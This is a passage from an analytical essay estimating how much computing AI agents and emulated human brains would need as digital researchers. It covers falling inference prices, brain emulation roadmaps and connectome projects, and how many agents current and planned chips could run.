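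Epoch's figure for FLOP per token also leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares each new token with the earlier ones. This step takes more arithmetic as the context gets longer. Denain and colleagues acknowledged that long contexts would lower utilization and that a more sophisticated estimate could model memory bandwidth directly.

### Do digital researchers cost more than digital office workers?

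To settle this, someone would need to compare how much computing AI uses to finish a research project with how much it uses for office work that would take a person just as long. The evidence from 2026 is less direct, but most of it suggests that research uses more computing.

The computing an AI researcher uses depends partly on how much context the model reads. Epoch estimated that if the world's 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips all ran Kimi K2.6, they could generate 20 billion tokens per second if the model read 8,000 tokens for every 1,000 it wrote, but only 500 million if it read 128,000. Kimi K2.6 scores about as well as GPT-5 on Epoch's index of general capability. Ordinary requests on OpenRouter average about 6,000 tokens of input and coding agents' requests about 25,000, while long coding sessions can reach several hundred thousand.

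Suppose a worker on Kimi K2.6 needs as many tokens as GPT-5 did on the software tasks, which is 28 to 280 per second over an eight-hour day. One chip could then support this many workers at a time:

| Tokens read per 1,000 written | Tokens written per second, per chip | Workers per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 5,900 | 21 to 210 |
| 25,000 | 1,800 | 6 to 63 |
| 128,000 | 150 | 0.5 to 5 |

If office work fits into short requests and research needs long ones, an AI researcher would use 40 times as much hardware as an AI office worker to write the same amount. The real gap is probably smaller, because Epoch assumed that the model rereads the whole context for every request, while agents mostly reuse their caches. Even so, the chips would have to fetch about 15 times as much cached context for each token the model writes.

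Current token use with AI tools provides more evidence. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, which Epoch converts to about 1 million output tokens per employee per day. Apple reportedly lets some of its software engineers spend up to $300 a day, enough for about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7. That is five times Meta's average, but Apple's figure is a limit for some engineers and Meta's is an average across the whole company, so the comparison is weak evidence of how many tokens research uses.

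Both figures fall within the 800,000 to 8 million tokens that Epoch's task-based method assigns to an entire digital worker, even though Meta and Apple still employ the people using the tools. The tools may let those people do twice as much, or many of the tokens may go to abandoned drafts and dead ends. If the second explanation is mostly right, the count of 7 million is too high.

Research may also require a more expensive model. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59 on its Intelligence Index and cost $1.04 per task. Claude Fable 5 scored 60 at about three times the cost. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 51 and cost around 80% less than Sol, or about $0.21 per task. An AI researcher that needed Fable 5 would cost about 15 times as much per task as an AI office worker that could use Luna. The ratio of computing used may be different, because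 these are prices and the developers' profit margins may differ.

An analysis by Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, suggests that length alone doesn't make work expensive. Agents succeed less often at longer tasks, but the long tasks they do complete are more likely than short ones to cost less than a set fraction of what a person would cost. A long research project could therefore be relatively cheap for an agent capable of finishing it.

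I expect a capable digital researcher to use perhaps ten times as much computing as Epoch's median worker, or about 5×10^14 FLOP/s, though this is little more than a guess.

 That is still inside Epoch's interval, and only half the 10^15 FLOP/s that the brain-based method assumed.

### How quickly the cost falls

Whatever a digital researcher costs at first, the price of a fixed level of performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Luke Emberson and David Roodman published this estimate in *The Plunging Price of Thought*, a September 2026 report summarized on Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page.

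The study used five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. For each score, it identified the cheapest model that could reach it at each date, counting the cost of all the tokens the model used. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese news report on the study, gives an example from GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. An OpenAI model released in January 2025 could answer about 81% of them correctly at 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents per question.

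The price falls fastest when a level of performance is new. On average, it drops 66% a quarter at first and 32% a quarter two years later. Over a full year, those rates would cut the price by factors of 75 and about 5. This may be because the first company to reach a new level can charge extra until its competitors catch up, though the study doesn't test this. If so, some of the fall comes from shrinking profit margins, and the computing needed has fallen less than the price.

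Better chips explain only a little of this fall in price. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, AI chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. That leaves an almost 9-fold annual fall to come from smaller models, better training, more efficient serving and lower margins. OpenAI reported that rewriting the low-level programs behind GPT-5.6 cut the cost of serving it by 20%. OpenAI also cut Luna's token prices by 80%, so such engineering gains can't account for the whole price cut.

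Models also need fewer tokens than they used to. According to Epoch AI, reaching about 27% accuracy on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, took 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and 5 million that December. The newer model cost more per token, so the total cost fell only about threefold. This is a decline of roughly 5-fold a year, much slower than the later estimate of 13-fold.

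Benchmarks probably exaggerate the savings for research. Developers can train models to do well on popular tests, and a good score doesn't guarantee useful work. Customers also don't switch every time a cheaper adequate model appears. Fortune (2026) reported that the average price American businesses paid per million tokens fell 41% from March to September, from $1.15 to 68 cents. At Epoch's rate, the price of fixed performance would have fallen 72% over the same six months.

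The best models haven't become cheaper to use in the same way. Epoch put GPT-5's price at $10 per million output tokens in 2025. At that price, a one-hour software task cost $1 to $10, compared with $50 to $100 for an engineer. GPT-5.6 Sol cost three times as much per token in 2026. Frontier training costs have also risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch research cited in Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*.

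Agents have been getting better even for customers with tight budgets, so more computing does not explain all of the progress. Redwood's analysis also measured the length of the longest tasks that models could complete at least half the time while staying under a cost cap, set as a fraction of what a person would cost. That length doubled at a similar pace under every cap.

Developers will probably spend more on each attempt until a model can do a researcher's whole job. After that, the model's owners can keep its level of skill fixed and let the cost fall. Epoch gives the example of an AI that can build the web interface for a complex economic model, but at a cost of $50,000. If the cost fell 10-fold each year, the same job would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two.

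The computing needed to run a digital worker can't keep falling 9-fold every year until 2100. For one of Epoch's digital workers, it would drop from 5×10^13 FLOP/s to less than one operation per second within about 15 years, which isn't enough to produce a single word in a lifetime.

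## How much computing would one emulated human brain need?

Unlike an AI agent, which can do a job in whatever way its training found, an emulation has to do it the way one particular brain would. The computing it needs therefore depends on how much of that brain's biology the program must copy. Tracking only the average activity of groups of neurons might take 10^15 FLOP/s, about the peak speed of one H100. Tracking every molecule would take about 10^43 FLOP/s, ten times what Bostrom thought a computer with the mass of a planet could do. Hanson's em economy assumes cheap ems, so it works only if the computing needed is near the bottom of this range.

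### Scanning, interpreting and running

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, set out the usual plan in a roadmap that grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford. It has three steps:

1. Scanning. Technicians preserve a brain with chemicals, cut it into very thin slices and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. This destroys the brain. Most people at the workshop thought the scan should resolve details of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometers (a nanometer is a millionth of a millimeter), because the thinnest nerve fibers can be less than 50 nanometers across.
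2. Interpretation. Software lines up the images, traces each neuron through them and finds the synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. The result is a wiring diagram called a connectome. The software must also identify the type of each cell and estimate how strongly each synapse acts.
3. Running. A computer updates the state of the neurons and synapses over and over, passing signals between them. The brain also needs a virtual body and surroundings, so that it has something to see and do.

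Sandberg and Bostrom, like Hanson, suppose that a program could emulate a brain without anyone understanding how the whole brain thinks, as long as it has a list of the brain's parts and rules for how each part responds to its neighbors. This works only if details below some level don't matter. A program that emulates an old computer, for example, copies the bits in the computer's memory and ignores the electrons in its circuits. If the brain has no such level, Sandberg and Bostrom accept that nobody can emulate it.

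They estimated that simulating a full set of muscles would take around 10^14 FLOP/s, and that simulating a world convincing to all the senses would take several times as much. They called the computing needed for the virtual world minuscule compared with that needed for the brain. That is true if the brain needs 10^18 FLOP/s, but if it needs only 10^15, the body and the world would add perhaps 50% to that.

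### How much detail to keep

The roadmap estimates how much computing a real-time emulation would need at several levels of detail. Each level in the table includes roughly everything in the levels above it.

| What the program tracks | FLOP/s | Memory, in terabytes | H100s at peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 50 | 1 |
| Each neuron's electrical pulses and the state of each synapse | 10^18 | 8,000 | 1,000 |
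| Voltages, currents and ion channels in each small section of a neuron | 10^22 | 10,000 | 10 million |
| Concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 10^25 | 10^6 | 10 billion |
| Concentrations of proteins, and gene activity | 10^26 | 10^7 | 100 billion |
| States of protein complexes | 10^27 | 10^8 | 1 trillion |
| Where in the cell the complexes are | 10^30 | 10^9 | 10^15 |
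| Every single molecule | 10^43 | 3×10^14 | 10^28 |

AI Impacts (2015), a group that studies the future of AI, cites the same three figures of 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25 FLOP/s. In an informal poll at the workshop, most participants expected emulation to need something between the second and fourth rows. Two were more optimistic, and two others thought that some parts of the model might need protein complexes or their locations, at least at first. Early emulations could well need more detail than later ones, because nobody will know yet which details can safely be left out.

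Even the range that most participants accepted spans a factor of ten million. A thousand H100s is a modest number for a large AI company. Ten million is two-thirds of the 15 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's sales records, and ten billion is more than 600 times that total.

### Working out one row

Each FLOP/s figure is the product of three numbers: how many things the program tracks, how many operations it takes to update each one, and how many times a second each is updated. For an emulation at the level of groups of neurons, the roadmap multiplies 10^13 connections by 1 operation per update and 100 updates per second, which gives 10^15 FLOP/s.

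The second row describes a spiking network, named after the brief electrical pulses, or spikes, that neurons send. Suppose there are 10^11 neurons with 10,000 synapses each, or 10^15 synapses in all. Updating a synapse takes 10 operations, and the program does this every millisecond:

> 10^15 synapses × 10 operations × 1,000 updates per second = 10^19 FLOP/s

The roadmap gives 10^18, but its own inputs imply 10^19. Its figure would be right for 10^14 synapses, which may be closer to the true number. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives a range of 10^14 to 10^15 synapses for the human brain. The roadmap's memory figure does follow from its inputs, since 10^15 synapses at 8 bytes each take up 8,000 terabytes.

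The third row is less certain. It divides the brain into 10^15 compartments, short sections of neuron that each have their own voltage. At 1,000 operations per update and 10,000 updates per second, the total is 10^22 FLOP/s. But the same row also lists 1,000 operations per millisecond, which would make the total 10^21. An appendix to the roadmap gives only 1.2×10^18 for the same number of compartments, apparently because it uses about 1,200 operations per compartment per second instead of per millisecond. Sandberg and Bostrom warn that their estimates are rough and debatable. They were mainly trying to forecast dates, and a tenfold error moves their dates by only about five years. An error of that size matters more when estimating how many emulations a data center could hold.

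The figure for a spiking network is probably too high, because it is based on updating every synapse every millisecond, even though most synapses are idle. Neurons in the human cortex typically fire between 0.5 and 4 times a second at rest. A program can update each neuron every millisecond but update a synapse only when a spike reaches it. If each neuron fires once per second, that requires 10^14 neuron updates and 10^15 synapse updates each second. At ten operations per update, the total is about 10^16 FLOP/s, roughly a thousandth of the figure above.

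The 2025 report by Zanichelli and colleagues supports a similar figure. It estimates that simulating a mouse neuron takes between 0.3 million and 4 million FLOP/s and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory, using models that treat the neuron as a single point or divide it into five compartments. If human neurons need the same resources, 86 billion of them would take between 3×10^16 and 3×10^17 FLOP/s and 1,300 to 2,600 terabytes of memory. Five compartments is a very coarse division. The roadmap assumes 10,000 per neuron, which explains most of the gap between these figures and its estimate of 10^22 FLOP/s.

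A spiking emulation might therefore take between 10^16 and 10^18 FLOP/s, or 10 to 1,000 H100s running at peak speed. Memory would require many more chips. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, one of the largest-memory chips of 2025, holds 288 gigabytes, so the roadmap's 8,000 terabytes would fill about 28,000 of them, and even 1,300 terabytes would fill about 4,500.

AI agents avoid much of this problem by sharing their parameters, but copies of an emulation would have less to share. In the roadmap's spiking model, 4 of the 8 bytes stored for each synapse record which neurons it connects, and copies could share those bytes while their wiring stayed the same. The other 4 describe the synapse's current state, which would diverge once the copies had different experiences. Sharing would then save at most half the memory, unless programmers found a way to store only the differences.

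### Matching a brain's abilities

A program might do everything a brain can do without copying one. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, estimated the computing this would take. He did the work for Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know when AI might be able to do what people do. He consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods:

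- The mechanistic method estimates the arithmetic needed to model neurons and synapses in enough detail to perform tasks as well as the brain does.
- The functional method starts with a part of the brain whose job existing programs can roughly do, and scales up. Moravec's calculation from the retina is an example.
- The limit method uses the brain's energy supply of about 20 watts. Erasing a bit of information costs a minimum amount of energy, so the supply caps how many bits the brain can erase per second. That also caps its FLOP/s, if each operation involves erasing at least one bit.
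- The communication method looks at how much information moves around the brain and compares it with what moves around inside computers.

The mechanistic method multiplies the number of synapses, the rate at which each receives spikes, and the number of operations needed per spike. All three are uncertain, so the estimates range widely, from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. The low end assumes 10^14 synapses that each receive one spike every ten seconds, with one operation per spike. The high end assumes 10^15 synapses that each receive one spike per second, with 100 operations per spike.

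Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, given the right software. He put the chance of needing more than 10^21 FLOP/s at less than 10%. The brain-based count of OpenAI's digital workers also used 10^15 FLOP/s per brain.

Emulating a brain can take much more computing than matching its abilities. A pocket calculator multiplies faster and more accurately than any accountant, with hardly any computing. Emulating an accountant doing long multiplication requires emulating her whole brain, including the parts she isn't using for the arithmetic. The emulation also has to preserve her memories, skills and habits, whereas a program that only matches her abilities could leave out anything that doesn't help with the work.

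An appendix to Carlsmith's report shows that "the brain's FLOP/s" can mean several things, even when the goal is only to match the brain's abilities. It could mean the computing needed by the most efficient program possible, by the most efficient one that works somewhat as the brain does, or by the most efficient one that people could find. The first amount might be tiny, but it is no use to anyone who can't write the program.

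Carlsmith's question is more useful for a population of researchers, because a digital chemist's software has to do chemistry well, whether or not it resembles anyone's brain. But his figure doesn't show that such software exists. Hanson argued that emulation would be a way around this problem.

### Simulations as large as a brain

Computers have been running networks with as many neurons as a human brain for about two decades:

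| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware | Times slower than real time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple spiking network, 2005 | 100 billion | 10^15 | 27 processors | 4.2 million |
| Six-compartment neurons in cortex-like columns, 2006 | 22 million | 11 billion | IBM Blue Gene supercomputer | 5,942 |
| Human-scale cerebellum, 2021 | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | K computer, 82,944 nodes | 578 |
| Digital Twin Brain, 2023 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 GPUs | 65 to 119 |

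The 2005 simulation shows that size alone doesn't make a brain simulation an emulation. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran it on a small cluster, and simulating one second took 50 days. The cluster couldn't store 10^15 synapses, so the program made up the connections again each time it needed them. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that this won't work for an emulation, which has to use the connections of a real brain.

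The later simulations store their connections but don't take them from a real wiring diagram either. The cerebellum (a region at the back of the brain that helps control movement) has most of the brain's neurons. Yamazaki and colleagues drew its connections at random from bell curves based on anatomical studies. Their model reproduced a simple eye reflex, with firing rates in the range seen in animals.

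Lu and colleagues based the Digital Twin Brain on much coarser brain scans, which divide the brain into cubes 3 millimeters wide. The scans gave them the density of neurons in each cube and the likelihood that two cubes are connected. They then adjusted the model until its activity resembled scans of a person looking at pictures, with a correlation of 0.75 across the cortex. But each cube contains a great many neurons, and very different wiring among them could produce similar average activity.

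These runs are slow partly because a neuron on one chip may connect to thousands on other chips, and every spike has to reach them. If speed increased in proportion to the number of GPUs, the Digital Twin Brain would need about 900,000 to 1.7 million GPUs of the same type to run in real time. It would probably need more, because spreading the neurons over more chips means more messages between them. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that memory and the links between chips now limit mammal-sized simulations more than raw processing power does.

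### Models with real wiring

Models of smaller brains can use actual connectomes. In 2024 the FlyWire project published the connectome of an adult female fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Software traced most of the wiring, and people spent 33 person-years correcting its mistakes. Another team has since released the connectome of a male fly's entire central nervous system, which has about 166,000 neurons.

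Philip Shiu, who also co-wrote the 2025 report, led a team that turned the FlyWire map into a working model. Each of the model's 127,400 neurons keeps a running total of the signals it receives, which decays over time, and fires if the total crosses a threshold. The team estimated the strength of each connection by counting its synapses and multiplying by a number that was the same for the whole brain. They set that number by stimulating the simulated fly's sugar sensors and checking how strongly a neuron that extends the mouthparts responded.

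The model then predicted what would happen when experimenters activated or silenced other neurons involved in feeding and grooming. Its predictions were correct in 91% of 164 cases. This is impressive for a model with one adjustable number, and it suggests that wiring alone can explain a good deal of simple behavior. But these circuits are some of the best understood in the fly. The model's neurons are silent until something stimulates them, and it leaves out most of the effects of neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that change how whole groups of neurons respond. The results don't show that a simulated fly built this way could learn or find a mate.

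Mouse connectomes cover only small pieces of the brain. The MICrONS project imaged a cubic millimeter of visual cortex, about 0.2% of a mouse's brain. That volume contains around 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, and the images take up more than a petabyte (1,000 terabytes). The project had also recorded many of the same neurons while the mouse was alive, so researchers can compare a cell's activity with its connections. By January 2025, people had checked and corrected only about 1,700 of the fibers that carry the neurons' outgoing signals.

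The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimeter, less than a millionth of the brain. Its first release included just 104 fully corrected cells.

### Is computing the obstacle?

In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom thought that computing power and money for large scanning facilities were the factors most likely to hold emulation back. They projected that $1 million would buy enough computing for a spiking model of a human brain by 2019 on the faster of two hardware trends, or by 2042 on the slower one. The 2019 date was too early, since a thousand H100s still cost far more than $1 million. But governments and companies have bought much larger machines, and nobody has emulated even a worm.

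The worm *C. elegans* is about a millimeter long and has 300 neurons. Biologists published its connectome in 1986, and OpenWorm, a volunteer project to simulate the whole animal, began in 2011. Its model can crawl, but it can't yet follow a smell or learn from experience as a real worm does. A more recent model called BAAIWorm has some simple senses and crawls in a realistic zigzag. Any laptop could simulate a network of 300 neurons, so a lack of computing can't explain the slow progress.

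One reason is that a wiring diagram leaves out a lot. Researchers stimulated neurons in the worm's head one at a time and measured how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often took different routes from those the wiring predicted, partly because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they have no synapse with.

The same problem gets much worse in larger brains. An electron microscope shows a synapse's location and size, but very little about which receptors and other molecules it contains. Those molecules help determine how strong the synapse is and how it changes with learning. To estimate strengths from behavior instead, researchers would need to record a large share of the neurons, ideally while stimulating some of them. The best recordings in mice cover about a million neurons at once, or around 1% of the brain. In people, the probes used during surgery record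 a hundred or so. Zanichelli and colleagues don't expect anyone to be able to record every neuron in a mammalian brain in the foreseeable future.

One proposed way around this is to learn how structure relates to function in small animals, then apply that knowledge to large ones. The larval zebrafish is a good candidate because it is transparent. Researchers have recorded more than 70,000 of one larva's roughly 100,000 neurons for two hours and are mapping the wiring of the same fish. This approach works only if synapses that look alike in fish and people do much the same thing, which might not be true.

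### The cost of a scan

Scanning a whole human brain would also be very expensive with current methods. In the human sample, experts spent more than 3.5 hours correcting each neuron. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, an essay on LessWrong, estimates that correcting a whole brain at that rate would take about 300 billion person-hours. That is 150 million people working full time for a year, which would cost $3 trillion at $10 an hour.

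This is the step that AI is most likely to make cheap. A system called PATHFINDER reportedly lets people correct neurons 84 times as fast, although its developers' results still need checking on other kinds of images. If it worked as well on human tissue, the $3 trillion cost would fall to about $36 billion. The LessWrong essay predicts that sufficiently advanced AI will eliminate this cost, leaving the physical work of slicing and imaging as the main constraint.

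Imaging an entire mouse brain in five years would take 40 to 50 of the fastest electron microscopes, by the 2025 report's estimate. A human brain is about 2,400 times as large, so imaging one in the same time would take around 100,000. The images would fill more than 2 zettabytes (2 billion terabytes), compared with perhaps 16 zettabytes of digital storage in the world in 2025. Compression could shrink the images about 100-fold, which would make storage a much smaller problem than the number of microscopes.

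Expansion microscopy might be cheaper. Researchers soak the tissue in a gel that swells, which spreads the synapses far enough apart to see with an ordinary light microscope. They can also label particular molecules, which would supply some of the information that electron microscopy misses. The research organization E11 Bio gives neurons combinations of proteins that act as barcodes, so software can match fragments of the same cell. In a small piece of mouse brain, automatic tracing was eight times as accurate with these barcodes as with a single-color label. However, researchers need engineered viruses to get the barcodes into living neurons, and nobody can yet reach every neuron that way.

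### Knowing whether it worked

Even with a perfect scan and a fast enough computer, someone would have to check that the program behaves like the brain. There is no standard test for this. Matching recorded activity isn't enough, because different settings of the neurons and synapses can produce the same activity, and a model with the wrong settings may fail when given new inputs.

Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood event that isn't in the diary, it would probably make up a memory. An emulation would either remember the event or find that it didn't. They use "emulation" only for a model that gets its answers through the same internal causes as the brain.

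An employer could accept a lower standard. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an emulation that can do a person's job from one that is conscious, or that is the same person as the original. A digital chemist would only need to be able to do chemistry. But it would have to keep the original's knowledge, because a generic human brain with a normal capacity to learn would first need years' worth of education, even if it could get through it quickly.

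### How skeptics and proponents see it

Skeptics can point to the Blue Brain Project, which spent years building a detailed model of part of a rat's cortex. Its most recent version has 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. The project lacked a connectome, a map of the real connections between neurons, so it grew artificial neurons in software and connected them where they came close together. The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected that the resulting connections are realistic only in a statistical sense. The model reproduced the results of several laboratory experiments, but the team had used some of those experiments to adjust it, so the match is weak evidence that the model works for the right reasons.

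This objection is weaker against models based on real connectomes. The deeper doubt is about how much biological detail matters. Learning may depend on proteins inside the synapse, on hormones, or on the brain's many cells that aren't neurons. If so, both the computing needed and the amount a scan has to capture move several rows down the table. The experts the 2025 report draws on disagree about this, and according to the report, only experiments can settle it.

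Proponents can fairly reply that progress has been slow with few people working on the problem, and that the methods are improving. By the 2025 report's estimate, fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. The cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the worm to around $100 for the larval zebrafish, and connectomes have grown from 300 neurons to well over 100,000. With a few billion dollars and good AI tools, the field might achieve more in ten years than it has since 1986. A convincing emulation of a fly or a fish would be the best sign of that, because it would show which details a model can leave out.

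Each person emulated has to be scanned and tested only once, but every copy needs its own computing. For a population in the trillions, the cost of running minds therefore matters far more than the cost of scanning them. A spiking emulation at 10^16 to 10^18 FLOP/s would need 20 to 2,000 times as much computing as an AI researcher, roughly guessed to need 5×10^14 FLOP/s. If emulation needs the roadmap's 10^22 FLOP/s, the ratio is 20 million. Chip owners who could run either would use AI agents for any research the agents can do.

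## How many digital researchers can existing and planned chips run?

If a digital researcher needs 5×10^14 FLOP/s, the rough guess made earlier, and chips achieve 20% of their peak, each researcher needs 2.5 H100-equivalents. A million H100-equivalents could then run 400,000 digital researchers at a time.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If all of these chips ran digital researchers, 8 million would be working at any moment. Working around the clock, they would work as many hours as about 34 million people, nearly three times the world's 12 million human researchers. Running a trillion digital researchers at once would take 125,000 times as many chips.

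These estimates assume agents that can do a researcher's whole job, which today's agents can't. If each agent needed only 5×10^13 FLOP/s, Epoch's median estimate for a digital worker, the same chips could run 80 million agents.

### Counting the chips

Epoch AI's count rose from more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026 to 20 million in May, mostly because the later count added sales from the end of 2025. The January data for Nvidia, which accounts for over 60% of the total, stopped in late October, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip production*. The May count covers sales through the end of December. Epoch AI now estimates about 16 million for the end of September.

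Some of the 20 million weren't running yet. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that its hardware took about three months to install. About 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025 if the delay between sale and use was one quarter, or about 12 million if it was two.

The count in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers the five largest designers of AI chips and doesn't subtract chips that have gone out of service. Few companies publish exact sales, so Epoch estimates them mostly from revenue and analysts' reports. For most chip models, the top of Epoch's 90% interval is about twice the bottom.

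Chip sales have kept growing in 2026. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter, double the quarter before, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Epoch's estimate for the same quarter of 2025 was about 0.8 million.

### Five growth rates

Epoch has published several growth rates for AI computing, and they measure different things:

| What grew | Growth per year | Period |
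|---|---|---|
| Capacity of the chips sold each quarter | 3.3-fold | Since 2022 |
| Capacity of the chips sold each quarter | 2.5-fold | Since 2024 |
| Total capacity of all chips sold so far | About 3-fold | 2025 |
| Capacity for 8-bit arithmetic | 2.6-fold | Year to the second quarter of 2026 |
| Capacity to serve agents | 4.6-fold | Same year |

Epoch AI presents the 3.3-fold rate (90% interval: 2.7 to 4.1) as growth in total capacity, but it fitted the trend to quarterly sales. This rate is higher than the 2.5-fold one mainly because it includes 2023, when quarterly sales grew about sixfold after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. There are some signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI notes that they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips.

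If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total will soon grow at nearly the same rate. The total tripled to 20 million H100-equivalents in 2025, so about 13 million of them were sold that year. Sales of 33 million in 2026 would bring the total to 53 million, 2.7 times the 2025 figure. Sales of 83 million in 2027 would bring it to 136 million, 2.6 times the 2026 figure.

The 4.6-fold rate is the most relevant to a population of agents, but it is also the riskiest to extrapolate because it covers a year when Nvidia's customers were switching to a new generation of chips with much more memory. The next year's chips might not improve by as much.

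### From memory shipments to agents

In October 2026, Li and Bye estimated how many agents the world could run on chips made from 2025 through 2027. They did this in four steps:

1. They projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, because a shortage of this memory limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make.
2. They converted the memory into chips, using Nvidia's GB300 as the unit. A GB300 holds 288 gigabytes, so a million terabytes would be enough for about 3.5 million of them.
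3. They multiplied the number of chips by the number of agents each could run at once. An agent here is one continuously running session of a model like those behind the coding tools Claude Code and OpenAI Codex.
4. They converted nonstop running into full-time employees, with each agent putting in the hours of 4.2 people.

Existing and planned chips could run enough agents on the most capable models of 2026 to match the working hours of about 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. Each agent works as many hours as 4.2 full-time employees, so that is roughly 33 million to 167 million agents running at once. The same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more efficient model, matching the hours of 8 billion full-time employees. An agent on one of the most capable models therefore needs about 11 to 57 times as much hardware as one on DeepSeek V4 Pro.

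Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a hardware benchmark that uses recorded sessions to measure how many coding agents a server can serve at once at an acceptable speed. A GB300 served 57.5 agents, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*. If DeepSeek V4 Pro runs about that well, 1.9 billion agents would need 33 million GB300s, or 83 million H100-equivalents. Each of those chips would then run between one and five frontier agents.

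A GB300 running one to five agents at 20% utilization provides each with between 10^14 and 5×10^14 FLOP/s. The guess of 5×10^14 FLOP/s for a digital researcher is therefore at the high end of what a frontier agent already uses, which seems about right for a job that involves more reading and thinking than most.

The number of agents per chip is hard to pin down, though. In the same benchmark, the older H200 ran only 1.4 agents per chip, 41 times fewer than the GB300, while in Epoch's own index the gap between the two chips is eightfold. The number of agents depends heavily on the size of the model and on how long each agent may take to answer. A large model can fill most of the memory in a small server, which leaves little room for the agents' records of what they have read.

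### How far to trust the estimate

Even the low end of the estimate of 140 million to 700 million is more than the roughly 100 million knowledge workers in the United States, and about 12 times the number of human researchers in the world. But the estimate counts hours worked rather than results, so an agent that spends its week on a problem it can't solve still adds 4.2 people to the total. Li and Bye acknowledge that agents can work much faster than people and that the quality of their work varies.

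The chips may also come into use later than 2027, since data centers must first be built to house them. The estimate assumes that every chip runs agents, leaving none for training new models, running experiments or recommending videos. If a fifth of the chips ran agents, the range would fall to 28 million to 140 million full-time employees.

Li and Bye used the same fraction to check their result against revenue. If 20% of the computing served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year, or $19,000 to $190,000 per full-time equivalent, which is roughly in the region of a human salary. But if the leading developers' revenues keep growing fivefold a year, they will reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Li and Bye concluded that companies may be building for even faster growth, and that this could produce a glut of agents.

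One reader, Duane McMullen, objected that "current prices" is a big assumption when prices halve every quarter. Five more halvings by the end of 2027 would cut the revenue to between $80 billion and $170 billion. That range is too low, because customers tend to move to better models instead of buying the old ones at lower prices. The average price American businesses paid per token fell 41% in six months of 2026. At that rate, revenue would come to between $0.7 trillion and $1.4 trillion, which would remove most of the mismatch without changing how many agents the chips could run.

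Even if the estimate is right, 167 million agents is only about one six-thousandth of a trillion. The 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro would still be less than one five-hundredth of a trillion.

### The older method: reuse the training computers

Before forecasters had data on how many agents a chip can run, they usually estimated how many copies of a model its developer could run on the computers that trained it. In a 2022 Cold Takes post, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky estimated that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each.

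The mathematics is simple. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token the model reads, and running takes about two. The same computers can therefore process three times as many tokens per second when running the model as they did when training it:

> copies = (3 × training tokens) ÷ (training time in seconds × tokens per second per copy)

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated on the blog Planned Obsolescence how many copies of GPT-4 could run on the computing power used to train it. His assumptions imply about 10^13 training tokens over 115 days, or 10^7 seconds. If each copy produces ten tokens per second, that computing power could run 300,000 copies.

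In the formula, the number of copies depends on how much text the model was trained on and how quickly. It doesn't depend on the number of parameters, because a larger model needs more computers to train as well as to run, and the two cancel out. Davidson assumed that each new generation would have ten times the parameters and ten times the data, so he expected 3 million copies of GPT-5 and 30 million of GPT-6.

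This was too low for GPT-5. Epoch's estimate of 19 trillion tokens a day for OpenAI comes to 220 million tokens per second, or 22 million copies at Davidson's speed. GPT-5 probably wasn't ten times the size of GPT-4, and Epoch guesses it had fewer active parameters than Davidson assumed for GPT-4. OpenAI also had many more chips than a single training run would use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI divided its computing about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025. In 2024, most of its research computing went to experiments rather than final training runs.

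Another error has the opposite effect. The formula doesn't account for the fact that chips usually run well below their training efficiency when they generate text one token at a time.

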